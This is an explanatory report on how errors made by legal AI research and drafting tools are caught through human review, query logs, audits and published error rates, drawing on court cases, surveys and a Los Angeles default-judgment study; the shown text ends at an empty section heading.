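# How errors in legal AI tools are caught: human review, query logs, external audits and published error rates

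## Legal AI tools, their errors and the four safeguards

Lawyers, judges and court staff use legal AI tools to research law, summarise case files or draft legal text. The tools are built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. They make mistakes, which can end up in a brief or a court order if nobody notices them. Four safeguards are meant to catch these mistakes: people review the output, the software records what users asked and received, outsiders audit the tool, and vendors or courts publish how often it goes wrong.

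### Three kinds of tool

AI research assistants answer legal questions in prose and attach citations. The two big American legal publishers sell the best-known ones. Thomson Reuters offers AI-Assisted Research in its Westlaw database, and LexisNexis offers Lexis+ AI. Drafting tools for lawyers write briefs, motions and contracts. Judicial drafting tools prepare memos, orders and draft rulings for judges.

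Learned Hand, a start-up founded in 2024, makes a tool of this last kind. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave it to half a dozen civil judges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), the software condenses hundreds of pages of motions and can draft a tentative ruling from samples of the judge's own writing. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement to test it, mainly for research memos. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported that the Los Angeles contract is worth roughly $314,000 and includes a plan to try the tool in criminal, family and probate divisions. Courts in some other countries have gone further. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts that build their own generative systems and Chinese courts where software finds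 similar cases and drafts judgments.

In practice the three kinds overlap. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the Washington Post that he uses a tool to build a timeline from the filings, suggest questions for the lawyers, and sometimes draft the ruling once he has made up his mind (Wu, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*). The risk of error therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the product's name.

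The main research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database of cases and statutes for passages that match the question, then passes them with the question to a language model, which writes an answer from both. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares answering with retrieval to an open-book exam and answering without it to a closed-book exam. A model asked for the year of an obscure decision may produce a plausible but possibly wrong year if it has no database entry to work from, which retrieval provides.

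RAG is most effective at preventing invented cases and less effective against other errors. Search systems usually rank documents by how closely the text resembles the query, but a lawyer also needs to know which court decided the case, when, and whether a later court overruled it. A new legal question may have no document that answers it. Even with the right documents, the model has to combine facts and rules from several of them, and it can get them wrong. Magesh and colleagues found all these kinds of error when they tested commercial tools in 2024.

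### How many judges and lawyers use them

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 (22.3%) responded. Linna believes this was the first survey of a random sample of federal judges about AI (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

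More than 60% of those judges had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any. Westlaw's AI research features were the most widely used (38.4%), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%). The most common use was legal research, reported by 30.0% of judges. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents that go into the case file.

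These figures are less certain than they look. On a later question, 51% of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", though fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. The researchers put the margin of error at about 9 percentage points, which accounts for random sampling but not for the 390 judges who never answered. If none of those 390 had ever used a tool, about 14% of the sample would be users, and if all of them had, about 91% would be. Neither extreme is plausible, but the researchers could not tell whether judges enthusiastic about AI were more or less likely to reply. Only six appeals judges responded, so the survey provides almost no information about them.

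The answers about staff matter more for the safeguards, because a judge who doesn't know that a clerk's memo came partly from a language model has no particular reason to check it for a language model's mistakes. Judges reported more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves (39.8% for legal research), and some wrote that they did not know what their clerks used. About a quarter had no official policy.

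Evidence on lawyers comes from less careful surveys, but it suggests that their use of generative AI is rising. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites one survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and a follow-up that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026.

### Six kinds of error

Most people call these mistakes hallucinations, but vendors don't agree on what the word means. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive apparently used it only for invented authorities, while another used it for any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. A vendor using the first definition can truthfully say its tool doesn't hallucinate, even if the tool gives many plausible but false answers.

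The errors are clearer when sorted by what went wrong. In the examples below, which are entirely invented, a tenant sues to get her deposit back, the landlord asks the court to dismiss the claim, and the judge has a tool write a memo.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The memo relies on *Harlan v. Brightwater Homes*, a case no court ever decided. | A search for the case |
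| Misgrounded citation | The memo gives a 21-day deadline for returning deposits and cites a real case about eviction notices. | Opening the case and looking for the deadline |
| Altered quotation | A real opinion has "may deduct cleaning costs". The memo prints "must deduct cleaning costs", in quotation marks. | A word-by-word comparison |
| Misstated holding | A court ruled for a tenant because the landlord filed late. The memo reports a general ban on cleaning deductions. | Reading the opinion and understanding it |
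| Wrong fact from the file | The tenant's statement has her moving out on 3 March. The memo has 13 March. | Checking the memo against the file |
| Error of omission | The memo leaves out a recent appeal ruling that binds this court and favours the tenant. | Repeating the research |

The categories overlap a little. A misstated holding with a citation attached is also a misgrounded citation, but it has its own row because a reader who opens the link finds a real case about deposits and cleaning and may well stop checking there. Some errors don't fit neatly into any row. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents its own list of citation errors, drawn from real court filings. The list includes citations that pair the name of one real case with the reference number of another. It also includes wrong page numbers, which make it hard to find a single sentence in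 a sixty-page opinion.

Their list covers only citations, so it omits misstated facts from the case file, which also occur. One judge in the federal survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A database of published cases would not catch that error, because the summary has to be checked against the court's own record.

The first five errors in the table appear in the text itself, so a reader can find them by comparing the citation, quotation or date with its source. Some take much more effort to find than others. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute. To catch a misgrounded citation, the reader must open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the memo's claim, which is why Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than outright invention. Software also finds some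 errors harder to catch than others. When Liu and colleagues tested language models as citation checkers, all but the weakest found most of the non-existent cases and mismatched names, but none reliably found wrong page numbers.

Even a diligent reviewer will not notice that a case is missing if they have only the memo, because an omission leaves nothing in it to check. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission "even in principle", since the only way to find the missing case is to redo the work the tool was supposed to save. That is slightly too strong, because some people can draw on knowledge from outside the memo. A judge who has handled deposit disputes for twenty years may notice at once that the leading case isn't there, and the tenant's lawyer has every incentive to point it out.

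### Where the safeguards come in

The four safeguards apply at different times. An external audit, done by someone who neither sells the tool nor depends on it, should take place before the purchase and at intervals afterwards, because vendors keep replacing the underlying models. Human review happens at every use. The Los Angeles court, for example, requires its pilot judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling. The query log runs in the background during use and records what the user asked, what the tool returned and what the user did with it. Published rates come later, once the tool has been used enough to calculate them. They may be error rates (the share of checked outputs that are wrong), edit rates (the share of drafts, or of their text, that users change before adopting them) or override rates (the share of recommendations that users reject).

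A short formula connects them:

errors remaining = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer or checking system notices. Suppose a court system produces 10,000 drafts a year with a tool, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. Reviewers then stop 400 of the 500 wrong drafts, and the other 100 go out.

A court could cut the 100 wrong drafts to 50 by buying a tool with half the error rate, 2.5%, or by raising the catch rate to 90%. But the two rates may not be independent. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias, and a tool that is nearly always right gives them little reason to stay alert. If the error rate fell to 2.5% but reviewers relaxed and caught only 60% of the errors, the court would still miss 100 wrong drafts.

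An average catch rate can also hide which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose 400 of the 500 wrong drafts contain errors visible on the page and 100 contain omissions. Reviewers who catch 95% of the visible errors and 20% of the omissions still catch 80% overall, but 80 of the 100 drafts they miss have omissions. It is safer to run the formula separately for each kind of error and add up the results.

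An error rate per citation also differs from an error rate per draft. If each citation has a 1% chance of being wrong and a draft contains twenty of them, about 18% of drafts will contain at least one bad citation, assuming the errors are independent. A vendor can therefore quote the 1% accurately while a judge is right to worry about the 18%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than older ones did, which raises the per-draft rate even when the per-citation rate stays the same.

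The formula also treats all errors as equal. Williams, borrowing from engineering risk analysis, breaks failure into frequency, severity and the likelihood that someone catches it before it does harm. The formula leaves out severity, so a wrong page number and a missing controlling case would each count as one wrong draft. Anyone using it has to decide beforehand which errors are serious enough to count.

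The query log records the number of outputs. None of the four safeguards directly reduces that number, but a court can do so by restricting the tool to certain tasks, as Los Angeles has by limiting its pilot to some civil motions. An external audit measures the error rate. Auditors run the tool on a stated task and compare its outputs with ground truth, the answers they accept as correct. The result can lower the error rate if it leads buyers to choose a better product or the vendor to fix the tool.

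Human reviewers determine the share of errors caught, but they can't measure it because they don't know which errors they missed. Someone else has to recheck a sample of approved drafts, which the query log makes possible, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. Publishing the error and catch rates doesn't change them by itself, but it lets people outside the court or company calculate how many errors get through, and it may embarrass someone into reducing that number.

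Nobody can do that multiplication yet for most tools. Williams found that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, but not how severe the failures are or how likely people are to notice them. Learned Hand says it tests its tool for accuracy and bias, but the company had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the California pilots in May 2026, so outsiders had no real figure to replace the invented 5%.

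## Human review: what reviewers catch and what they miss

A reviewer normally receives a finished text, such as a memo, a draft order or a list of recommendations, with citations attached. The reviewer doesn't see the searches the tool ran or the documents it retrieved but didn't use, unless the product displays them. The text is also fluent, which makes it harder to doubt. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about the limits of human oversight, cites research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to read, and language models write readable text whether or not it is accurate.

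### What a careful check involves

Suppose the tool's memo in the tenant's deposit dispute has twenty citations and thirty facts from the file. If the reviewer needs one minute to look up each citation, six to read enough of each case to see whether it supports the memo, and one to check each fact against the file, she will spend almost three hours (20 + 120 + 30 = 170 minutes). That doesn't include searching for omissions, which would mean repeating the research.

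These times are invented, and a judge who knows the leading cases will be faster. But hardly anyone has three hours to check one memo, so reviewers open the citation that looks odd, or the two the ruling depends on, and trust the rest.

Naito states the constraint as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

If the number of documents that need review in a given period (V), multiplied by the reviewer's time per document at the depth the institution wants (L), is larger than the reviewing time available (C), some documents get no review or all of them get a less thorough one. Naito has not fitted this inequality to any court, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

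### Four minutes a case in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant never responded. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, so in most of these cases court staff have to find any defects in the claim without a defendant to point them out.

They have very little time to do so. According to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff, and its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. In those four minutes they check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. (The four minutes is an estimate from weekly caseloads and staff hours. Nobody stood there with a stopwatch.)

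The researchers, most of them at Stanford, audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts from the original lender. A practising lawyer trained law students to apply guidelines that the team had developed with the court's judges and attorneys. Three students independently reviewed each case, taking an average of 14.1 minutes per review, and the team treated the majority answer as correct.

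They found that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments altogether, for example because the plaintiff sued too late or had not proved that it owned the debt. In 10%, the amounts didn't match and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, there were errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before getting a judgment.

Court staff had reviewed these cases by hand, so the audit measures what people miss under time pressure without AI. If the 4% rate held across 30,000 requests, the court would grant about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. That estimate is uncertain because 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. The sample also covers only debt buyers. But the researchers counted no error wherever a student had marked the answer "unclear", which lowers their figures.

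The court can't easily fix this by telling staff to slow down. Its 30,000 cases a year take 2,000 hours at four minutes each, and would take about 7,000 hours at the students' 14.1 minutes.

### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues then built a legal AI tool, the Default Assistant, to help with this review. For each requirement, the tool retrieves pages from the case file, and a language model picks out the relevant quotations and tables. Ordinary matching software searches for those passages in the original filing and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can open the quotation on the original page, usually with the passage highlighted.

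To test it, they recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and split them at random into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups used a website with the same case files and checklist of requirements, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations. Each student reviewed twelve cases and had up to ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

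Students with the tool decided 5.3 percentage points more requirements correctly (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time. They saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, which works out to a little over four minutes per case instead of almost six. That is roughly the pace Los Angeles staff already keep without the tool.

| Requirement | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy aided | Tool alone | Time saved | Defects found, unaided / aided |
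|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved, and recent enough to sue | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% | 29 / 31 of 32 |
| Balance proved at the time the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% | 11 / 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's last known address stated and proved | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% | 13 / 12 of 19 |
| Every later owner of the debt named and proved | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% | 3 / 3 of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% | no defects |
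| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% | no defects |
| Final request asks for no more than the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% | 11 / 17 of 18 |

The counts in the last column come from multiplying out the published rates. Only the first three accuracy gains are statistically significant. All the time savings are significant except those for the debt's later owners and the debtor's agreement.

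Most of the accuracy gain came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students rejected many sound claims. On the last payment date, only 41% of their rejections were right, compared with 57% for students using the tool. Across all seven requirements, the published figures imply that the tool cut false alarms from about 143 to 76, but raised the number of defects found only from 67 to 75 out of 89.

Unlike the unaided students, the court rejects too few requests. In a random sample of about ninety, it had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. A tool that mainly stops people from rejecting sound claims would help such a court less than the headline figure suggests. But Worledge and colleagues think the study may have missed an improvement because the unaided students rejected claims so readily, and that this improvement would show up among court staff,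 who rarely reject them.

One result in the table supports them. In six of the eight extra defects, the plaintiff's final request asked for more than the original complaint. Accuracy on that requirement barely moved because false alarms rose too, but a defendant would care a lot about those six, since each one costs somebody money. The researchers write that the change reflects only one or two cases, which doesn't fit their own rates. Recall, the share of defects found, fell from 68% to 63% on one requirement, the debtor's address, but that is a single case out of nineteen and could easily be chance.

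The trial also measured automation bias. The tool's recommendation was wrong on about 7% of requirements. Students overruled most of these mistakes but accepted some that unaided students got right on the same cases. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, but it recurred across requirements. The tool still helped overall, because students gained more from accepting its good advice than they lost from accepting its bad advice.

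It is uncertain how far these results apply to a real court. The participants were students doing the task for the first time, while court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases. Both groups had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure doesn't include, and more time per case than staff get. They also used the tool for only one session. Someone who has seen it get two thousand cases right may check the next one less carefully, and the researchers plan a year-long study with the court to test this.

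The study's measurements have some problems. The people who built the tool also ran the test. The students who set the ground truth agreed least, after allowing for chance, on the written-off balance, where the tool also appeared to remove the largest share of errors (62%). With twelve cases each, 66 students should produce nearly 400 reviews per group, but the analysis uses 204, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

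### Reviews that never happened

In the summer of 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with generative AI. Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't in the case, misquoted a statute and relied on declarations from four people who had no involvement in the case, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* also lists fake quotes attributed to defendants among the errors in the two rulings.

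Both judges explained what had happened in letters meant for the Senate that October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a chambers policy that he had given only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search product, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. In both chambers, drafts normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software. Both judges say these two early drafts went onto the public docket without that review.

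If that is right, the rulings don't show how many errors those reviews catch, because nobody carried them out. The lawyers in the cases found the mistakes instead, which took three weeks in New Jersey.

Neals has put his ban on generative AI in writing and tightened his review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. The printouts should stop fabricated cases, but they would not have caught the wrong parties, irrelevant declarations or misquoted statute in Wingate's order. A second clerk will find errors like those only by checking the draft against the docket and the statute.

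In *Campos v. Munoz*, a San Diego dispute over a dog, a court commissioner looked at an order that cited two fake cases and signed it. The appeal court's opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, traces the problem to a Reddit article about pet custody that described a nonexistent case, *Marriage of Twigg*. One of the dog's owners cited it in a declaration, and her lawyer cited it in a letter along with a second fake case. The other side's lawyer didn't notice, and when the commissioner ruled against her client and told her to write up the order, she included both cases.

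Anyone who looked up *Twigg* at the volume and page given would have found a criminal case. The losing side raised the problem only during the appeal, about a year later. The first lawyer then insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and supplied more false publication details, which she conceded may have come from AI tools. She later explained that she had assumed the citations were sound because they were in the court's record, but the court had relied on the lawyers for them.

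The appeal court held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on fictional cases, but it left the order in place because the losing side's lawyer had drafted it and never objected. The court fined the first lawyer $5,000. Barmann (2026), a supervising trial judge, writes in *Don't sign blind* that courts had assumed for decades that the authorities lawyers cite exist. That assumption saved time and was reasonable when inventing a convincing case took effort.

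A trial judge can rely on a fictitious case even after opposing counsel has promptly pointed out the errors. Volokh (2026), in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*, reports that this happened in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a protective-order case that reached a California appeal court in May 2026.

### A policy that nobody followed

Law firms have tried to keep AI errors out of court filings with internal rules. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, lawyers for both sides filed briefs citing non-existent cases. The city's lead lawyer was a partner at a Texas firm whose standard operating procedure required lawyers to independently verify the output of its AI research software, but she did not do so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order*, dated 8 June 2026, also finds that she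 knew the software was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the briefs. None of the four lawyers had checked the citations, and one of the local lawyers had not read the documents before letting his co-counsel add his signature. The court discovered the problem when it couldn't find the cited cases. It barred the two lawyers who wrote the briefs from appearing before it for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. It also removed the two local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each.

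Williams uses *Withers* to argue that a policy can't replace evidence, because the policy in that case required lawyers to verify without specifying how much verification the tool and task needed. The general point is sound, but the case is a poor example because the lawyer did no verification and would probably have ignored more precise instructions too.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case about prison conditions, the firm also had internal controls against false citations, and a lawyer ignored them. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* notes that the false citations appeared in two routine discovery motions, the sort of filing a busy lawyer is least likely to reread.

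Automation bias probably explains some of this, and haste explains some of the rest. Naito cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare, and miss a disproportionate share of them. Bad experiences may help. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. But these were the students' own reports, and careful checkers are also more likely to come across fabrications. Bad experiences don't always help, either. Two months after apologising to the court at the sanctions hearing, one of the lawyers in *Withers* filed two more documents with false authorities in a bankruptcy case.

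### Does the draft sway the judge?

Review can also fail when the draft contains no mistakes that a reviewer could look up. Suppose a tool drafts a tentative ruling for the landlord, and its citations and facts are all correct. The judge reads the draft first and finds the landlord's case convincing, though she might have ruled for the tenant if she had started with the filings. Critics of judicial drafting tools worry about this effect, called anchoring, in which what people see first pulls their later judgment towards it.

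Judges are also prone to anchoring. In a 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues, which *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes, experienced legal professionals shifted the sentences they proposed towards a random number. In one version, they rolled the dice that produced the number themselves. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several more studies that found anchoring in legal decisions.

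The findings about dice may not apply to draft rulings, however. The dice influenced only one number, the length of a sentence, and came with no reasons, whereas a draft gives reasons that a judge can examine and reject. But the dice influenced participants who had every reason to ignore them, and a draft ruling may well influence judges more because it is relevant, well organised and usually right.

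The usual reply is that law clerks' drafts also anchor judges. Judges have worked from clerks' drafts for generations, and in *Campos* the court worked from a draft by one of the parties. This shows that courts already tolerate anchoring, which is a good argument against banning AI drafts while allowing clerks' drafts, but it doesn't show that anchoring is harmless.

AI tools also differ from clerks. A judge gets to know a clerk's weaknesses and can ask why the draft came out as it did. She can ask a language model too, but Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. Clerks also differ from one another, so one clerk's bias towards landlords may be offset by another's towards tenants. But if forty judges use the same product and it slightly favours landlords, it influences all forty in that direction.

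Anchoring therefore matters most where the judge has real discretion, such as in deciding how much weight a tenant's explanation deserves, because the reviewer can't look up the answer. The Los Angeles students mostly corrected the tool when it was wrong about something they could check on the page, such as whether a debt buyer stated the date of the last payment.

### When checking takes longer than the work

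A different objection grants that reviewers can find the errors and asks whether the exercise is worth it.

time saved = time by hand − time with the tool − time to check

Suppose the deposit memo would take four hours by hand, and the tool produces it in twenty minutes. After the 170-minute check described earlier, the reviewer has saved fifty minutes. If she then spends another hour and a half searching for missing cases, the memo takes forty minutes longer than it would have by hand. Williams uses a term from earlier work, the "verification-value paradox", to describe how the tool's efficiency increases the need to check its output by hand, and how that checking often cancels most of the gain.

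The lawyer or judge then has a few options, according to Williams. They can turn down the task, do it without the tool, check all of the output, or check part of it and accept the risk on the rest. They can also split up the task and use the tool only for the parts where they know its reliability and can verify its output. Under the professional rules Williams examines, a lawyer can't skip the check entirely.

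The Los Angeles trial shows that the paradox doesn't always hold. Aided students were faster and more accurate, because confirming an answer took less time than finding it. If the tool quotes a last payment date from page 31 of the file, the student can read page 31 instead of searching the whole file. Students saved around 30% or more of their time on the four requirements that involved this kind of search. They saved less where they already knew where to look (7%, for the debtor's agreement) or had to reason through several documents (18%, for the debt's successive owners).

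Legal research is harder to check. A debt file averages about 55 pages, and the law lists what it must contain. The case law on deposits has no such limits, so a reviewer must search it again to confirm that a memo has missed nothing. The argument about the effort of checking is strongest here, and the trial does little to weaken it.

It also assumes that people do the full check. Presumably, some of the time lawyers save with these tools comes from skipping checks, as both lead lawyers in *Withers* did, and the saving may disappear once somebody looks up the cases.

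### Changing how people review

One remedy for anchoring is to make the judge decide before she sees the draft. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge, sometimes has a tool draft the ruling after he has made up his mind. This order keeps the draft from influencing the outcome, provided that the judge formed her view from the filings and not from the same tool's summary of them. It does less to catch errors in the text, because a judge who has decided for the tenant may read a draft for the tenant too kindly. *Man and machine* lists confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, among the biases researchers have studied in legal decision-makers.

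A reviewer could get more out of reviewing a draft by also writing down, before opening it, the two or three authorities she expects it to cite. If one is missing, she has found an omission that rereading the draft would probably never have shown her. This takes a few minutes, but it only works if she knows the area of law.

Checklists help reviewers catch omissions by listing what should be present. A reviewer with "sworn declaration" on her list will notice that the file lacks one. Worledge and colleagues suspect that the checklist helped even the unaided students in their trial, who rejected more bad claims than the court had. But both groups used it, so the trial can't show how much it helped. A checklist also won't include last month's appeal ruling unless someone updates it. Checklists suit repetitive work with fixed requirements better than research.

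Showing the quotation in its source makes checking quicker, which matters when a reviewer has only four minutes. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations that merely described the model's reasoning increased people's reliance on wrong recommendations, while evidence that people could verify reduced it in some studies. In a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither time nor quality.

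The Los Angeles trial doesn't isolate this effect, because no group saw recommendations without quotations. Highlighting a sentence could also lead readers to miss an exception two paragraphs later that changes its meaning.

A court can also measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in drafts. If reviewers find 40 of 50, the rate is 80%, though with so few errors the true figure could be between about 67% and 89%. The planted errors should cover every kind, including omissions, because reviewers who are good at spotting fake citations may still miss other errors. The tester can create an omission by deleting a controlling case from a good draft.

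Planting errors should also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert, but reviewers who know about the scheme may start looking for the planted ones and neglect everything else. A planted error could reach the docket, since drafts are sometimes docketed by mistake, as Neals and Wingate discovered. A court would need to keep a list of the planted errors and block every seeded draft from the docket until someone had removed them. Seeding copies of old cases would be safer.

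## Query logging: what is recorded and who may see it

When a court order contains a mistake, the order itself seldom helps to show where the mistake came from. In *AI and the Courts*, Lebovits (2026), a trial judge in Manhattan, lists signs that a language model wrote a text, such as impossible page numbers and polished reasoning that never applies the law to the facts. He doesn't accept these signs as proof, and he calls detection software notoriously inaccurate. He thinks the best evidence is a record of how the text was produced: draft histories, clerks' emails, document metadata and logs of the prompts (instructions) that users typed into the tool.

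### What a useful log contains

A query log may only list who opened which tool and when. That is enough to count users, but explaining an error in the tool's output requires a record of every stage that produced the text. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a record "decision–action lineage". It covers the source data, retrieval, the model's recommendation, the decision and its effects.

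Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute sent the tenant his list of deductions 26 days after she moved out. The judge signs an order dismissing her claim on the ground that he had 30 days. But the legislature cut the deadline to 21 days last year, and the tenant's lawyer points this out. The log for this invented order might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and role | The judge's law clerk |
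| Task | Draft order on the landlord's motion to dismiss |
| Prompt | Draft an order granting the motion. The tenant left on 3 March and the landlord sent his deductions on 29 March. |
| Documents supplied | Complaint, motion, lease |
| Tool and model version | Product name, model release of 2 May, legal database as of 1 June |
| Sources retrieved | The deposit statute before its amendment, and two older cases |
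| Output | Six citations, and a sentence giving the landlord 30 days |
| Final text | The same sentence, with two typing errors corrected elsewhere |
| Reviewer | The judge, who opened one of the six links |
| Time | Draft produced at 10:42, approved at 10:58 |

An investigator can work backwards from the signed order. The final text matches the output, so nobody added the error while editing. The output matches the statute that the tool retrieved, so the model didn't introduce the error either. The retrieved statute was out of date, which makes this a retrieval error. Either the database lacked the amendment or the search ranked the old version above the new one, and rerunning the search on the 1 June database should show which. The court can then look for every other draft that relied on the old statute. This may be the most valuable use of the log, because the same fault has probably affected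 other tenants.

Different log entries would indicate a different cause. If the tool had retrieved the amended statute and still written 30 days, the error would have arisen in generation. If the output had given 21 days and the final text 30, a person would have introduced the error. The prompt can also be the source, since the tool may repeat the mistake of a clerk who types that the landlord met the 30-day deadline.

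Wherever the error came from, review also failed, because the judge approved the sentence. The log also shows that the tool couldn't address the tenant's arguments because her reply to the motion wasn't among the documents supplied.

If the tool passes only a paragraph of each retrieved source to the model, the log should keep that paragraph, not just the source's title. The log should also keep the output, because the same prompt can produce different text on a second try, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Vendors usually add their own instructions to the user's prompt, and if the log leaves those out, an investigator may blame the model for following them.

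### Who has to keep logs

New York's courts log judges' prompts through Microsoft's software. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits judges and staff to approved products, requires training and makes users review what the tools produce, but the version that took effect in October 2025 has no clause on logging, retaining or inspecting prompts.

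Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the court system's preferred chatbot, runs inside the courts' own Microsoft account. Citing Microsoft's documentation, Lebovits reports that the product logs and retains prompts and responses for audit and for eDiscovery, the search of electronic records for litigation. He infers that the state's Office of Court Administration may retrieve them for compliance, discipline, litigation or record-keeping, and advises judges to treat prompts as "institutional records, not private notes". The advice is sound, but it rests on one judge's reading of a vendor's terms. He gives no retention period and no procedure for approving a search.

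Judges could easily have assumed their conversations were more private than they were. New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes Copilot Chat as a private model with virtually no risk of leaks to the public. Lebovits points out that this doesn't mean only the user can read the conversation.

The European Union has written logging into law. Its AI Act of 2024 counts as high-risk, with some exceptions, any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. That covers most judicial drafting tools, but not a law firm's research assistant. Three provisions deal with logs:

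- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and major changes, and to monitoring the system in use.
- Article 19 makes the provider, usually the vendor, keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.
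- Article 26(6) puts the same duty, with the same minimum, on the deployer, which here means the court.

Article 12 lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It doesn't expressly require a court's log to contain the prompt, the retrieved passages or the signed text, so a vendor could argue that a much less detailed record complies. Courts have to keep only the logs "under their control", so if the vendor hosts the tool and holds all the logs, a court may have nothing to keep unless its contract provides for a copy.

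None of these duties binds courts or their vendors yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For court systems, they now start on 2 December 2027.

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, adopted a policy on AI use in its district courts. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that the policy covers district judges and the employees who assist them, and forbids them to use AI to reach findings or judgments. According to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025), they must keep detailed audit logs of every use of AI, including the tools used and the verification they carried out. Universidad de los Andes' *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in a register of public-sector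 AI policies, classes the document as an internal policy.

The Kerala duty, as Storyboard18 describes it, covers a record of human checking, which automatic logs miss. Microsoft's software, for example, can store a prompt and a response without recording whether anybody then looked up the cases. But the people who should have done the checking presumably write the Kerala entries themselves, and Storyboard18 mentions no requirement that they keep the prompt or the output.

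Some American judges make lawyers responsible for keeping records of their AI queries. Yeary (2026) describes a standing order from Judge Kang, a federal judge, that requires lawyers who use AI tools to keep records of all their prompts so they can show that they complied with the order.

### What a log leaves out

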